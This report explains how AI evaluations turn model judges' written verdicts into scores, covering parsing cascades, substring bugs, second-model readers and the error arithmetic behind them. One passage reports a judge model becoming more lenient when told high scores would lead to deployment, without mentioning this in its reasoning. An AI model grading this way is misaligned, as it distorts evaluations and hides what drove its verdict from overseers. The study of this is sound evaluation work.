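# Stacked model judges and verdict-parsing errors in AI evaluation

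## From a judge's written opinion to a reported score

A model judge is a language model that assesses another language model's answers. An evaluator gives the judge a question and an answer, and the judge writes an opinion that normally ends in a decision. Before the evaluator can average these opinions into a score such as 70%, each one has to be converted into a label, such as 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Mistakes in this conversion change the score even though the answers and the judge's opinions stay the same.

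The tested model is the model whose answers are being judged, the verdict is the judge's decision, and the reader is whatever turns the judge's written text into a countable label. The reader is rarely a person. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, it is a program that tries six kinds of text pattern in turn and returns "Undefined" if none matches. *Context Over Content* (2026) used a program that looks for the words SAFE and UNSAFE and passes the text to a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, only when its rules find no verdict. Some pipelines routinely use a second model to read or summarise the judge's opinions, as Starace, Jaffe and colleagues did in *PaperBench* (2025). Such a pipeline is called a stacked judge.

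### Why evaluators use model judges

A program can mark a multiple-choice exam by comparing letters, but it cannot easily mark a travel blog post about Hawaii, one of the tasks given to models in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Human graders can, but they are slow and expensive, so Zheng and colleagues tried language models as graders. They found that the strongest, GPT-4, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another.

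Model judges can be much faster and cheaper than human graders. PaperBench tests whether AI systems can reproduce published machine-learning research, and Starace and colleagues found that a human expert could need tens of hours to grade a single attempt. Their model judge graded one for about $66. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) reports that its best method used less than a thousandth of the time and money that non-expert human graders required. Its accuracy matched or beat theirs in several cases, though the human comparison was a small pilot. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, describes automated grading, often by a language model, as increasingly central. It recommends that evaluators check their judges against human judgements on a representative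 sample.

Verdicts mostly come in three forms. In the first, the judge marks an answer correct or incorrect depending on whether it meets a requirement. PaperBench, for example, breaks its 20 papers down into 8,316 separate requirements, has the judge pass or fail each one, and uses a weighted average of the results as the score. The second form is a pairwise comparison, in which the judge picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, reduces every output to A, B or Tie. The third form is a number. Zheng and colleagues asked for a rating from 1 to 10 in double square brackets, while *Jury Duty* (2026) required the judge to reply with only a single integer from 1 to 5 and retried up to five times if it returned anything else.

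The effect of a reading mistake depends on the form of the verdict. With correct-or-incorrect verdicts, one mistake flips the result for one answer. With ratings, a program that takes the last number in "4 out of 10" records a 10. Pairwise comparisons often require reading two verdicts, because many judges favour whichever answer comes first. Zheng and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won twice, so one misread verdict could turn a win into a tie.

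### One answer through the chain

Suppose an evaluator asks what year the Suez Canal opened. The tested model answers that it opened in November 1869, after ten years of construction. The judge receives the question, this answer and a reference answer, "1869". It writes that the year matches the reference and that the remark about construction does not matter. It ends with a verdict line, which is a line in a fixed format requested by the prompt: "Verdict: CORRECT". In this example, a short program reads the judge's text. It uses a regular expression (a text pattern) to find the word after "Verdict:" and stores a 1. After the last question, the program adds up the labels and divides by the number of questions to get the score.

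Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write the whole procedure as a set of nested functions. They audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of questions with a scoring procedure attached, on ten models. The score of model *m* is

S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

where D is the dataset, P the way the questions become prompts, I the generation of answers, E the extraction and scoring of those answers, and A the averaging. A judge and its reader both sit inside E. They can fail independently of each other, and S is a single number that does not separate them.

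### Two texts to read

An evaluation may first have to extract the answer from the tested model's response, such as "1869" in the Suez example, and this step can go wrong even when there is no judge. Verma (2026) isolated this effect in *Inference for Reasoning Models* by having Qwen3-8B answer 1,319 school mathematics problems once and scoring the same responses with three extraction rules. Taking the last number in each response gave a score of 90.37%, and taking the number after a set marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which searched for phrases such as "answer is", often picked up intermediate arithmetic and gave 54.59%.

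Both readings can occur in one pipeline. In *MedBrowseComp* (2025), a benchmark of medical research questions, the judge fills in three fields: the final answer it has extracted from the tested model's response, its reasoning, and a "yes" or "no" on whether that answer is correct. The judge does the first reading when it extracts the answer, and a program does the second when it looks up the last field. If such a judge extracted "ten" from the Suez answer, it would compare ten with 1869 and write "no", and the program would record that "no" accurately.

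Verma's spread of almost 36 points concerns the reading of a tested model's answers, so it can't be used to estimate how often a reader misreads a judge's verdict.

### Four errors

If the tested model instead answers 1896, and the judge overlooks the swapped digits and writes "Verdict: CORRECT", the reader stores a 1. Improving the reader cannot fix this error, because the judge's verdict is wrong. Judges are wrong fairly often on hard questions. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured agreement between model judges and finance professionals on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. On questions that GPT-4o could not answer itself, its agreement with the experts in pairwise grading was only 0.16 when it used its own answer as the reference.

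A different failure occurs if the judge writes "The year is right and I would accept this answer", and stops. A person would understand the verdict, but the regular expression finds no verdict line and returns nothing, which is a parsing failure. Zheng and colleagues reported such cases in 2023 in a column labelled "Error", and Krumdick and colleagues dropped one small model as a judge because it could not keep to the output format. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) describes a variant that is harder to notice, in which the judge returns a well-formed but empty record in JSON, a text format for structured data. The program accepts the record as valid even though it contains no verdict.

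Misreading is worse, because the program returns a label that differs from the judge's. Suppose the judge writes "Verdict: INCORRECT" and the program checks whether the text contains the string CORRECT. INCORRECT contains that string, so the program stores a 1. This happened in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026), a study of whether small models abandon right answers when users push back. Its first judged run recorded 190 CORRECT verdicts and no INCORRECT ones.

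Finally, the judge may abstain. For example, the tested model answers "in the 1860s", and the judge writes that it cannot tell whether a decade is precise enough and ends with "Verdict: UNCLEAR". This may not be an error, since the doubt may be justified. Krumdick and colleagues let their human experts choose "Not Sure", and for 14% of the examples the three experts either reached no consensus or agreed on "Not Sure". An abstention is a problem only when the score needs a label for every answer. Parsing failures and abstentions both leave a missing verdict, and evaluators have to decide whether to count the item as wrong, exclude it or send it back to the judge.

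### Why a wrong label leaves no trace

A stored label doesn't show how it was produced, so a 0 from a misread "correct" is identical to a 0 from a bad answer and counts the same in the average. A parsing failure at least leaves a gap that someone can count. Aamir and Bin Adil noticed their bug only because it gave a very small model an absurd 100% accuracy on trivia questions, although they had read transcripts in which the model answered wrongly. Had the bug affected one verdict in twenty, the accuracy would have looked ordinary and they would have had little reason to check. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that bugs can distort results without showing up in aggregate statistics, and recommends that evaluators keep full logs of what the judge wrote. Evaluators can then parse the logged text again after fixing the parser.

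In a worked example, a judge marks 700 of 1,000 answers correct and 300 incorrect. The reader records 5% of the "correct" verdicts as incorrect and 1% of the "incorrect" verdicts as correct.

| Judge's verdict | Recorded as correct | Recorded as incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 665 | 35 | 700 |
| Incorrect | 3 | 297 | 300 |
| Total | 668 | 332 | 1,000 |

The reported score is 66.8%, not 70%. Thirty-eight labels are wrong, but three of the mistakes cancel three others, so the score moves by 32 answers. In general, if *p* is the share of "correct" verdicts, *a* the share of those that the reader flips, and *b* the share of "incorrect" verdicts that it flips, then

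reported score = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

and the direction of the distortion depends on *p*. With these error rates the reader lowers the score of any model with more than one "correct" verdict in six, and raises the score of any model with fewer. A low-scoring model on a very hard benchmark would look slightly better than the judge thought it was.

The 70% may itself be wrong, because the judge makes errors too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates such errors with a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 70% of incorrect ones (its specificity). This judge overstates accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the true figure is above 75%. A formula can remove the bias if the evaluator has good estimates of both rates. In our example, if 667 of the 1,000 answers are really correct,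 this judge accepts about 600 of them and about 100 of the 333 wrong ones, for a total of 700. The reader's mistakes then happen to lower the score to 66.8%, which is almost exactly the true accuracy, so fixing the reader's bug would make the reported score less accurate.

### Equal verdicts, unequal scores

A reader's mistakes have little effect on how models rank if its error rates are the same for every model. With the reader above, two models with 70% and 60% "correct" verdicts would score 66.8% and 57.4%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 9.4, but the order stays the same.

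Error rates that differ between models are more damaging. Suppose the judge marks 700 of 1,000 answers correct for each of two models. The reader flips 5% of the "correct" verdicts for the first model and 10% for the second, along with 1% of the "incorrect" verdicts for both. The reported scores are then 66.8% and 63.3%, a 3.5-point gap created entirely by the reader's errors. Even if the judge had marked 730 of the second model's answers correct, that model would still have scored lower than the first, at about 66.0%.

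A reader can treat two models differently even when the same judge writes all the opinions, because the judge's text depends on the answer being judged. A long or hedged answer may draw a long or hedged opinion, and a judge that quotes the answer adds the answer's wording to the text that the reader searches. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support* found that judges' output failures varied with language and prompting strategy and rose sharply in particular configurations, so judges could well fail at different rates on models that answer in different languages.

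The clearest measurements of this unevenness come from Berriche and colleagues, who compared rules for extracting answers from tested models' output. The choice of rule affected eight of their ten models, and the median gap in score was 1.3 points. But Primus-Merged, a small cybersecurity model, scored 0.3% on one benchmark when its output had to match the answer exactly and 80.0% when it only had to begin with the answer. An extraction rule that works for most models can still badly distort one model's score, and an error rate averaged over all the models would not reveal this.

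### Four views and what divides them

Evaluators disagree about how to handle verdict-parsing errors. Some would read verdicts with fixed rules, which take little compute and always give the same text the same label. Others prefer a second model, which can understand verdicts that depart from the required format. A third group would restrict the judge's output so that little is left to interpret, and a fourth would accept some error, measure it across the whole chain and correct the score. These approaches can be combined, but the case for each depends on three disputed questions. The first is how often verdicts are unreadable. If they almost never are, a second model or a restricted format solves a small problem and may add new ones. The second is how to score a missing verdict, which matters most when some models have more missing verdicts than others. The third is what agreement checks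 detect, because a comparison with human labels may show that some labels are wrong without showing whether the judge or the parser caused the error.

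## Reading verdicts with fixed rules

Fixed rules take almost no compute and treat the same text the same way every time, which makes mistakes quick to repair. Aamir and Bin Adil generated answers separately from grading them, so they could correct a grading mistake by repeating about 1,000 judge calls per model, which took minutes, without repeating the hours of generation. If the judge's opinions are stored, corrected rules can be applied to them with no new judge calls.

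Rules are also much easier to inspect than a language model. A reviewer who doubts a label can find the pattern that produced it.

The strongest argument for fixed rules is probably that a regular expression can't be swayed by the text it parses. *Context Over Content* tested whether judges grow more lenient when the prompt includes a sentence about what their scores will mean for the tested model. One judge, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, marked 33.1% of a set of borderline-harmful responses unsafe under a neutral prompt. When the prompt included a sentence saying that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users, the share fell to 23.3%, and the judge's written reasoning never mentioned the added sentence. The experiment tested only judges, but a second model used to read their verdicts would also be exposed to persuasive text and might be swayed in similar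 ways.

### From one tag to a cascade

The simplest rule matches a tag that rarely appears in ordinary prose. In the pairwise prompts of Zheng and colleagues, the judge ends its response with `[[A]]`, `[[B]]` or, for a tie, `[[C]]`. The regular expression `\[\[([ABC])\]\]` matches the tag and captures the letter.

Judges don't always follow the format. One may write [A] with single brackets, and another may write that Assistant A gave the better answer. Developers usually respond by adding a pattern for each variant and trying the patterns in order, as a cascade. They then have to decide which pattern goes first and which match counts when a pattern fits in several places.

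*SLMJury* uses six levels to decide whether a judge called an answer correct:

| Level | What the program looks for | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CORRECT or INCORRECT inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that models often use for final answers | High |
| 2 | Either word in bold | High |
| 3 | A labelled verdict, such as "verdict: ..." or "my judgement: ..." | Medium |
| 4 | A reply, first line or first word that is, or starts with, "correct" or "incorrect" | Medium |
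| 5 | A sentence template, such as "the solution is ..." | Medium |
| 6 | The last "correct" or "incorrect" anywhere in the text | Low |

The program stops at the first level that matches. If that level has several matches, it uses the last one, on the assumption that a model's final statement is its verdict. Level 6 does not match "correct" directly after "in", so it does not find "correct" inside "incorrect".

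The study needed this range because its two prompts called for different reply formats. One required a single word within 10 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and levels 4 to 6 parsed most of those replies. The other allowed 8,192 tokens of reasoning followed by a boxed verdict, which level 1 normally parses.

The levels are applied in order, and "last match wins" applies only within a level, so a boxed CORRECT halfway through an opinion overrides a plain "I now think this is incorrect" at the end. Level 6 is riskier because it matches the word "correct" and ignores negation. As described, it would record "I cannot call this correct" as a "correct" verdict. Level 6 verdicts rightly get a low confidence rating, but their stored labels look the same as those from level 1.

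Applying the rules in a good order can also prevent the last-number mistake with ratings. *SLMJury* reads ratings from 1 to 5 with a separate cascade, which looks for phrases of the form "4 out of 5" before falling back on the last whole number in the text.

### A model at the end, or no guessing

*Context Over Content* asks its judges to write "Verdict: SAFE" or "Verdict: UNSAFE" on its own line, and reads the reply in up to four stages. The first searches for the keywords, testing for UNSAFE before SAFE because "UNSAFE" contains "SAFE". The second uses regular expressions to find variant wordings. The third converts a numerical score into a label using a threshold. The fourth, used only if the first three fail, sends the text to GPT-4o-mini.

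This cascade found a verdict in all 18,240 judgments. Full coverage is weak evidence of accuracy, because a last stage that can label almost any text will push coverage towards 100% whether or not its labels are right.

Misreadings would probably not overturn the study's main result, however, because equal error rates shrink a difference between prompts just as they shrink a gap between models. If the reader flips a share *a* of UNSAFE verdicts and *b* of SAFE verdicts under every prompt, a true change of Δ in the share of UNSAFE verdicts appears as

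measured change = Δ(1 − a − b)

With 2% errors in each direction, a true drop of 9.8 points would show up as 9.4. Errors could create a false effect only if their rate differed between prompts.

*PRIMEAPE* uses a stricter rule, under which its parser extracts explicit verdicts and counts a missing or unparsable one as an error by the judge. The parser must also match each verdict to its question, because in the study's main condition a single reply covers relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. With 2,205 pairs of responses, each judge should return 11,025 verdicts.

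The study reports three measures of output quality. Strict format compliance is the share of replies that follow the requested format. The valid-verdict rate is the share of expected verdicts that the parser recovers, which ranged from 62.7% for the weakest judge to 100% for the best. Rationale presence is the share of expected verdicts that come with an explanation of at least three tokens. The first two measures can differ because a reply can break the format and still state its verdict plainly. The difference shows how much the valid-verdict rate depends on the parser's tolerance of format errors.

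A parser like this one records no verdict where *SLMJury*'s sixth level would guess. The judge loses a point, perhaps unfairly, but the missing verdict shows up in the valid-verdict rate, while a wrong guess would not.

### The parser that could not find a wrong answer

Aamir and Bin Adil reported a substring bug that shows how much damage the order of two tests can do. They asked a small model trivia questions, pushed back on each answer in one of four scripted ways, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge the model's final answer. The judge could return CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED (the model dropped its answer without giving another) or UNCLEAR.

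Their parser tested for the string CORRECT first, and INCORRECT contains that string, so the parser read every INCORRECT verdict as CORRECT. The first judged run, a 50-question pilot, therefore produced 190 CORRECT verdicts, 10 RETRACTED and no INCORRECT. In the earlier example's notation, the parser flipped none of the "correct" verdicts and all of the "incorrect" ones, so *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. The reported score is then p + (1 − p) = 1, however accurate the model's answers are.

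That impossible score revealed the bug. Elsewhere, Aamir and Bin Adil give pilot figures for 96 exchanges that began with a right answer, four for each question. This implies that the model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had actually answered 24 of the 50 questions correctly. It scored 46.6% on a larger pool of 300 questions.

The bug would also have hidden every "flip", which is what the study was designed to measure. A flip is an exchange in which the model starts with a right answer and ends with a wrong one, so recording it requires an INCORRECT verdict, which the broken parser could not produce. In the main run, with a working parser, the same model flipped in 41.8% of exchanges.

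The fix was to match whole words and test INCORRECT first. Either change alone would have sufficed for a bare label. Evaluators can also avoid the problem by choosing labels such as PASS and FAIL, neither of which contains the other. As a more general check, Aamir and Bin Adil recommend examining the distribution of verdicts before trusting the labels, looking for zero counts of outcomes known to occur and accuracies too high for a model of that size.

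Their study contains a second example of substring-matching errors, this time in reading the tested model's answers. A program that searches for the right answer marks "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" as correct when the right answer is Mars. Replacing that program with the judge changed 134 of 772 labels for Qwen and 170 of 792 for a small Llama model, and raised the measured rate of giving in by about 18 and 24 percentage points, respectively. The errors were concentrated in cases where the model gave in, because a model that abandons an answer tends to name it. Judges' opinions can cause the same error, since a judge explaining its decision often mentions the verdict it rejected.

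### Failure rates on tested models' answers

Much of the research on how accurately regular expressions extract text looks at tested models' answers. In *xFinder* (2024), Yu, Zheng and colleagues compared evaluation frameworks and found that the regular expressions in the best one extracted answers with 74.38% accuracy. Their smallest extraction model, with 500 million parameters, reached 93.42%.

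Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) ran 36 open models on 15 benchmarks in *BERT-as-a-Judge*. They asked each model to end its response with "Final answer:" and the answer, and used a regular expression to capture the text after those words. They took the true labels from a large model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, which agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of 3,212 annotations. The table gives the percentage of responses in which the regular expression found nothing, for six of the models and five of the benchmarks.

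| Tested model | MMLU (general knowledge) | GPQA (graduate science) | SQuAD-v2 (reading) | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH (competition maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 94.1 | 83.0 | 38.6 | 6.3 | 54.1 |
| Llama-3 1B | 9.0 | 36.4 | 33.9 | 28.1 | 84.9 |
| Llama-3 8B | 2.6 | 25.2 | 9.8 | 1.2 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.9 | 7.4 | 0.3 | 25.4 | 92.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
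| Qwen-3 32B | 0.1 | 7.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 6.3 |

Larger models usually follow the format better, but Llama-3 70B is an exception. It failed to follow the format on 92.1% of MATH problems, compared with 18.5% for Llama-3 8B. The benchmark matters as much as the model. EuroLLM 1.7B almost never produced a readable answer on MMLU but nearly always did on GSM8K. Some failures on hard math problems may be unfinished responses, since the researchers cut every response off at 2,048 tokens.

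Parsing failures were often a smaller problem than failures to match the extracted answer to the reference. On reading tasks, the rules found an answer in nearly every response from Gemma-3 27B but still put its accuracy 28.7 points too low, because the extracted text did not match the reference closely enough. On a mathematics benchmark, Falcon-3 7B gave the right answer, 45, but the comparison failed because the model had wrapped the number in typesetting commands.

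This second kind of error should affect verdicts less, because a judge picks from a few fixed labels, while the answer to a reading question can be phrased in many acceptable ways. But a short list of options doesn't always prevent it. On multiple-choice questions, where the answer is one letter, the rules understated Qwen-3 32B's accuracy by 23.8 points, and only half a point of that came from parsing failures. The model dropped about 18 places in a ranking of the 36 models.

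### A small classifier in place of the rules

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues proposed replacing the rules with a classifier. They started from EuroBERT, a 210-million-parameter model that reads a whole text at once, and trained it on about a million examples, each containing a question, a tested model's answer, a reference answer and Nemotron's label. The classifier outputs a probability that the answer is correct instead of a written opinion, so there is no verdict to parse. The evaluator counts any answer with a probability above 0.5 as correct. The classifier takes about 200 milliseconds per answer on an ordinary laptop processor.

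They also tried a hybrid that applies the rules first and calls the classifier only when the rules find nothing. The figures show how often each method agreed with the Nemotron labels:

| Type of task | Rules alone | Rules, then classifier | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8% | 90.5% | 97.7% |
| Reading | 73.0% | 75.2% | 89.2% |
| Mathematics | 87.3% | 89.9% | 93.9% |

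The Nemotron labels contain mistakes of their own, and the paper gives a correction for them. If *A* is a method's agreement with the labels and *ρ* is the labels' agreement with humans, then

agreement with humans = (2ρ − 1)A + (1 − ρ)

With *ρ* at 97.5%, the classifier's 97.7% on multiple choice becomes 95.3%, and the 88.8% for rules becomes 86.9%. The formula assumes that a method's errors are unrelated to Nemotron's, which is doubtful for a classifier trained on Nemotron's labels. But the assumption makes little difference here, because the classifier's agreement with humans would still be 95.2% if it had copied all of Nemotron's mistakes.

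The hybrid's results are the most relevant to people who build cascades. It closed less than a fifth of the gap between the rules and the classifier on multiple choice, and about a seventh on reading. It did better on mathematics, where more of the errors were parsing failures. The classifier never received the answers that the rules had found but marked wrongly. The GPT-4o-mini stage in *Context Over Content* has the same limitation, because it can recover verdicts that the rules missed but never receives the ones they misread.

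### The reply from those who favour rules

Supporters of rules can answer that careless rules cause these failures. A parser should tolerate harmless variation, its author should test it on awkward cases, and the prompt should require a verdict line. A small test suite shows what each of these measures contributes. Suppose three parsers process the same five opinions, and all three ignore capitalisation. The first uses the faulty substring test. The second applies Aamir and Bin Adil's repair to the whole opinion. The third reads only the word directly after "Verdict:", and uses the last such line if there are several.

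| Judge's text | Intended verdict | Substring, CORRECT first | Whole words, INCORRECT first | Last verdict line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict: INCORRECT | Incorrect | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Nothing here is incorrect. Verdict: CORRECT | Correct | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |
| Verdict: CORRECT. No, the digits are swapped. Verdict: INCORRECT | Incorrect | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect |
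| This answer is not correct. | Incorrect | Correct | Correct | Nothing found |
| \*\*Verdict:\*\* CORRECT | Correct | Correct | Correct | Nothing found |

The substring reader gets three of the five wrong, which the first test would have revealed before the pilot began. The repaired reader still gets two wrong because it searches whole opinions, which contain words that are not verdicts. The verdict-line reader misreads none but fails to find two verdicts. It misses one because the asterisks that mark bold type come between the colon and the label, and a pattern that skips asterisks would recover it. The other opinion has no verdict line. A rule loose enough to catch it, such as a search for the last "correct", would return the opposite verdict.

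So a parser can tolerate variations in punctuation with little risk, but if it also accepts free prose, it will misread some of the replies it would otherwise have failed to parse. For example, the loosest of the three extraction rules that Verma compared lowered a tested model's score by more than 30 points because it picked up intermediate arithmetic.

There is good evidence that requiring a format works for capable judges. *SLMJury*'s parser found a verdict in more than 99.8% of the replies from each of its top judges, with both the one-word and the boxed format. The paper's accuracy figures also give a rough upper limit on how often the parser misread a verdict. On GSM8K, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus wrote out its reasoning before giving a boxed verdict, and its recorded verdicts matched a programmatic answer check 98.41% of the time. If misreadings are equally common among right and wrong verdicts,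 the parser misread at most about 1.6% of this judge's verdicts, because a higher rate would have pulled the match below 98.41% even for a perfect judge. The limit is 1.1% for one-word replies from Qwen3-14B, which matched 98.90% of the time.

These ceilings apply to strong judges checking school mathematics against a reference answer. On harder or more subjective tasks, judges make more errors of their own, so the same calculation gives a much looser limit. There is less evidence for test suites, and it comes mainly from bugs that a test would have caught. A suite covers only the phrasings its author thought of, so someone still needs to read a sample of real opinions. Aamir and Bin Adil read all 11 of the pilot's RETRACTED and UNCLEAR verdicts by hand and checked samples of them in the larger runs, but they did not compare the judge with a full set of human labels.

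## Reading verdicts with a second model

All three parsers in that test suite failed on the sentence "This answer is not correct", which a language model should read easily. That is the main reason to use a model to read verdicts. It can find a verdict in the first line or the last, in bold type or in wording no developer anticipated, so nobody has to write a new pattern for each new judge.

The other argument is that if a second model will read the judge's opinion, the judge can ignore formatting and use its whole reply to work through the answer, which supporters expect to improve its verdicts. Room to reason does seem to help. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested models that check mathematical answers and found strong potential in those that reason at length before deciding, even without training for the task. They handled cases that would take a lot of work to cover with hand-written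 rules. But a judge can reason at length and still finish with a verdict line, so this argument favours a second model only when the judge can't be relied on to write that line.

A model reader costs more than a rule and is harder to inspect. The more serious problem is that it may judge the case again, and if it disagrees with the judge, it could record its own verdict instead of the judge's.

### PaperBench's judge and reader

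PaperBench, which Starace and colleagues released at OpenAI in April 2025, uses o3-mini as the judge and GPT-4o to read the judge's verdicts. For each requirement, the judge receives the research paper, clarifications from the paper's authors, related requirements, and the relevant files from the attempt. If the files are too long to fit, the judge first ranks them and then sees only the most relevant.

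The judge replies in free text. It first describes what a correct attempt would contain, then compares the files with that description, and then gives a score of 0 or 1 with its reasons. The prompt requires a score every time and asks the judge to explain any doubts in the discussion.

GPT-4o then converts the reply into three fields: `score`, which should be 0 or 1; `explanation`, a short summary of the judge's reasoning; and `valid_score`, a true-or-false flag for whether the reply contained a valid score. Suppose the judge writes that the training code exists but omits the learning-rate schedule, "so I can't count this as met". GPT-4o should return a score of 0, a one-line summary about the missing schedule, and a flag set to true. If the judge's reply breaks off before it reaches a decision, the flag should be false. Without the flag, GPT-4o would have to invent a score for such a reply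 or break its output format.

To test the grading, Starace and colleagues built JudgeEval, a set of partial attempts at five papers that people had graded by hand against each requirement. The pipeline with o3-mini as judge reached an F1 of 0.83. F1 combines precision (the share of requirements marked as met that the human graders also marked as met) with recall (the share of requirements met according to the humans that the pipeline also marked as met):

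F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Both were 0.83 here, averaged across the papers. Random marking scored 0.49. The results for four of the five judges they tried show how much depends on the judge and the kind of requirement:

| Judge | Overall F1 | Is the code written? | Did it run? | Do the results match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
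| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

These figures compare the final stored label with a human grade, so they reflect the choice of files, the judge's decision and GPT-4o's reading together. Starace and colleagues report no separate error rate for GPT-4o's reading. The calculation used above for *SLMJury* gives only a weak upper limit here. With 83% accuracy, GPT-4o could have misread up to 17% of verdicts. The true rate is probably far lower, since an F1 of 0.94 on matching results would be unlikely if GPT-4o had misread many of those replies, and it has no obvious reason to read them better than the ones about code. Someone could easily check by comparing the 0 or 1 in a few hundred of o3-mini's replies with the stored scores.

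Inspect Evals, a public collection of evaluations, includes an unfinished port of the benchmark by Starace and colleagues. The port's documentation lists one model that tries to replicate the papers and one that judges the attempts, but no separate reader model to interpret the judge's verdicts. According to the documentation, evaluators should keep the judge the same when comparing tested models. The same advice should apply to the reader, but evaluators can follow it only if the documentation identifies the reader.

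### A reader that has to quote

MedVision, a benchmark that asks models to locate and measure things in medical images, publishes scores that count an answer only if it is inside a pair of `<answer>` tags. A correct measurement in bold type or in a `\boxed{}` command therefore counts as a miss. MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing* describes a second pass in which a language model, Gemma-4-31B, re-reads every response from 18 tested models. The page calls this model a judge, but in this report's terms it is a reader of the tested models' answers.

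The reader is designed to extract answers without judging them. It never sees the image or the reference answer, and it is not asked whether a value is correct. It must quote the sentence in which it found the answer. A program then locates that quotation in the original response and takes the digits from it, so a number that the tested model never wrote can't enter the results. The reader can supply an answer only where the strict rule found none. The code that computes the metrics stays the same.

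| Task | Responses | Rejected by the rule | Parsed by the rule | Parsed after re-reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour and lesion size | 43,938 | 23.0% | 77.0% | 89.7% |
| Angles and distances | 37,080 | 26.2% | 73.8% | 90.1% |
| Detection | 415,278 | 6.6% | 93.4% | 98.4% |

The reader recovered between 55% and 76% of the rejected responses, depending on the task. Rejection rates varied widely across models. The rule rejected 85% of Llama-3.2-11B's tumour and lesion responses, and re-reading them raised that model's parsing success from 14.5% to 97.9%. On angles and distances, Qwen2.5-VL-32B had the highest rejection rate, at 90.8%. A recovered response contains a usable answer, but the measurement may still be wrong.

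A response remains unparsed either because the tested model declined or stopped early without stating an answer, or because the rule failed and the reader's output was unusable. MedVision labels the second kind "undetermined", and it makes up about 0.4% of all responses. The table implies that about 3% of responses remain unparsed after re-reading, so in most of these the tested model never gave an answer. The strict rule alone could not have distinguished those cases from bad formatting.

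MedVision calls the improvement a floor, because the reader may have missed answers in some undetermined responses. That would hold if every recovered answer were the one the tested model intended, but the quotation check proves only that the text contains the number. If a response to the Suez question says "Work began in 1859 and the canal opened in 1869", the reader could quote the first half, extract 1859 and pass the check.

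Allowing the reader only to add answers protects the published scores from its mistakes, but it also leaves in place any answer that the strict rule misread. The hybrid of rules and classifier that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested has the same limitation. *Promptception* (2025), a study of how prompts affect models that process images, also applies a regular expression first, then uses GPT-4o mini for responses in which the expression finds no clear option letter. MedVision improves on this by having its model read every response and reporting how often the model and the rule agree on the responses that the rule could parse. Evaluators may then notice the rule's misreadings, although the pipeline won't correct them.

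Unlike fixed rules, the reader gave different outputs between runs on identical hardware, even with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. MedVision traces this to small numerical differences in the software that runs the model, and advises saving and publishing the reader's outputs rather than relying on a rerun to reproduce them. Each saved output is stored with a fingerprint of the prompt that produced it, so readings from different prompts can't be mixed unnoticed. The full sweep takes about 13 hours on two H100 graphics processors.

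The same precautions could apply to a judge's opinions. The reader would receive the opinion without the question, the tested model's answer or the reference, and would have to quote the sentence that states the verdict. The separation would be less complete than in MedVision, because judges quote the answers they assess and often repeat the reference.

### How accurately models read

*LogicSkills* (2026), a formal logic benchmark, measured its reader model's errors directly, again on tested models' answers. The reader converted each response into a standard format for scoring. The study sampled 100 responses, right and wrong, and asked GPT-4o whether each extracted answer matched the response, regardless of whether the answer was correct. GPT-4o flagged five. A person reviewed those five and ten of the other 95, and found one clear error and one ambiguous case. In the clear error, the tested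 model had changed part of its answer midway and the reader kept the earlier version.

The study reports an extraction accuracy of 98–99%. That figure depends heavily on GPT-4o having caught the errors, because a person checked only ten of the responses it didn't flag. Finding no errors in those ten is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an error rate as high as 26% among the rest. I would be surprised if the rate were close to that, but a larger human sample would have been easy to collect.

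Other comparisons favour models over rules, though most of them combine reading an answer with marking it. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) applied several extraction rules to the same output from a reasoning model and got different answers. One rule took a provisional answer from the middle of the model's reasoning. Another, which takes the last option letter, returned "C" because an option used C as a unit of measurement. The paper proposes Answer Regeneration, which replaces direct extraction with a further pass through a model.

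*xVerify* (2025) trained a model to check final answers, whereas *xFinder* only extracts them. The model outperformed every rule-based framework and every judge in the comparison, including GPT-4o. The rule-based frameworks had particular trouble finding final answers in long reasoning. The technical report *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) correlates human labels with those from regular expressions and from a model judge, and gives this comparison as its reason for relying on the model judge. A human annotator checked 100 answers from each of three models on each of four benchmarks, 1,200 in all. In both studies the model decides whether the answer is right as well as what it is, so neither study gives a separate error rate for reading the answer.

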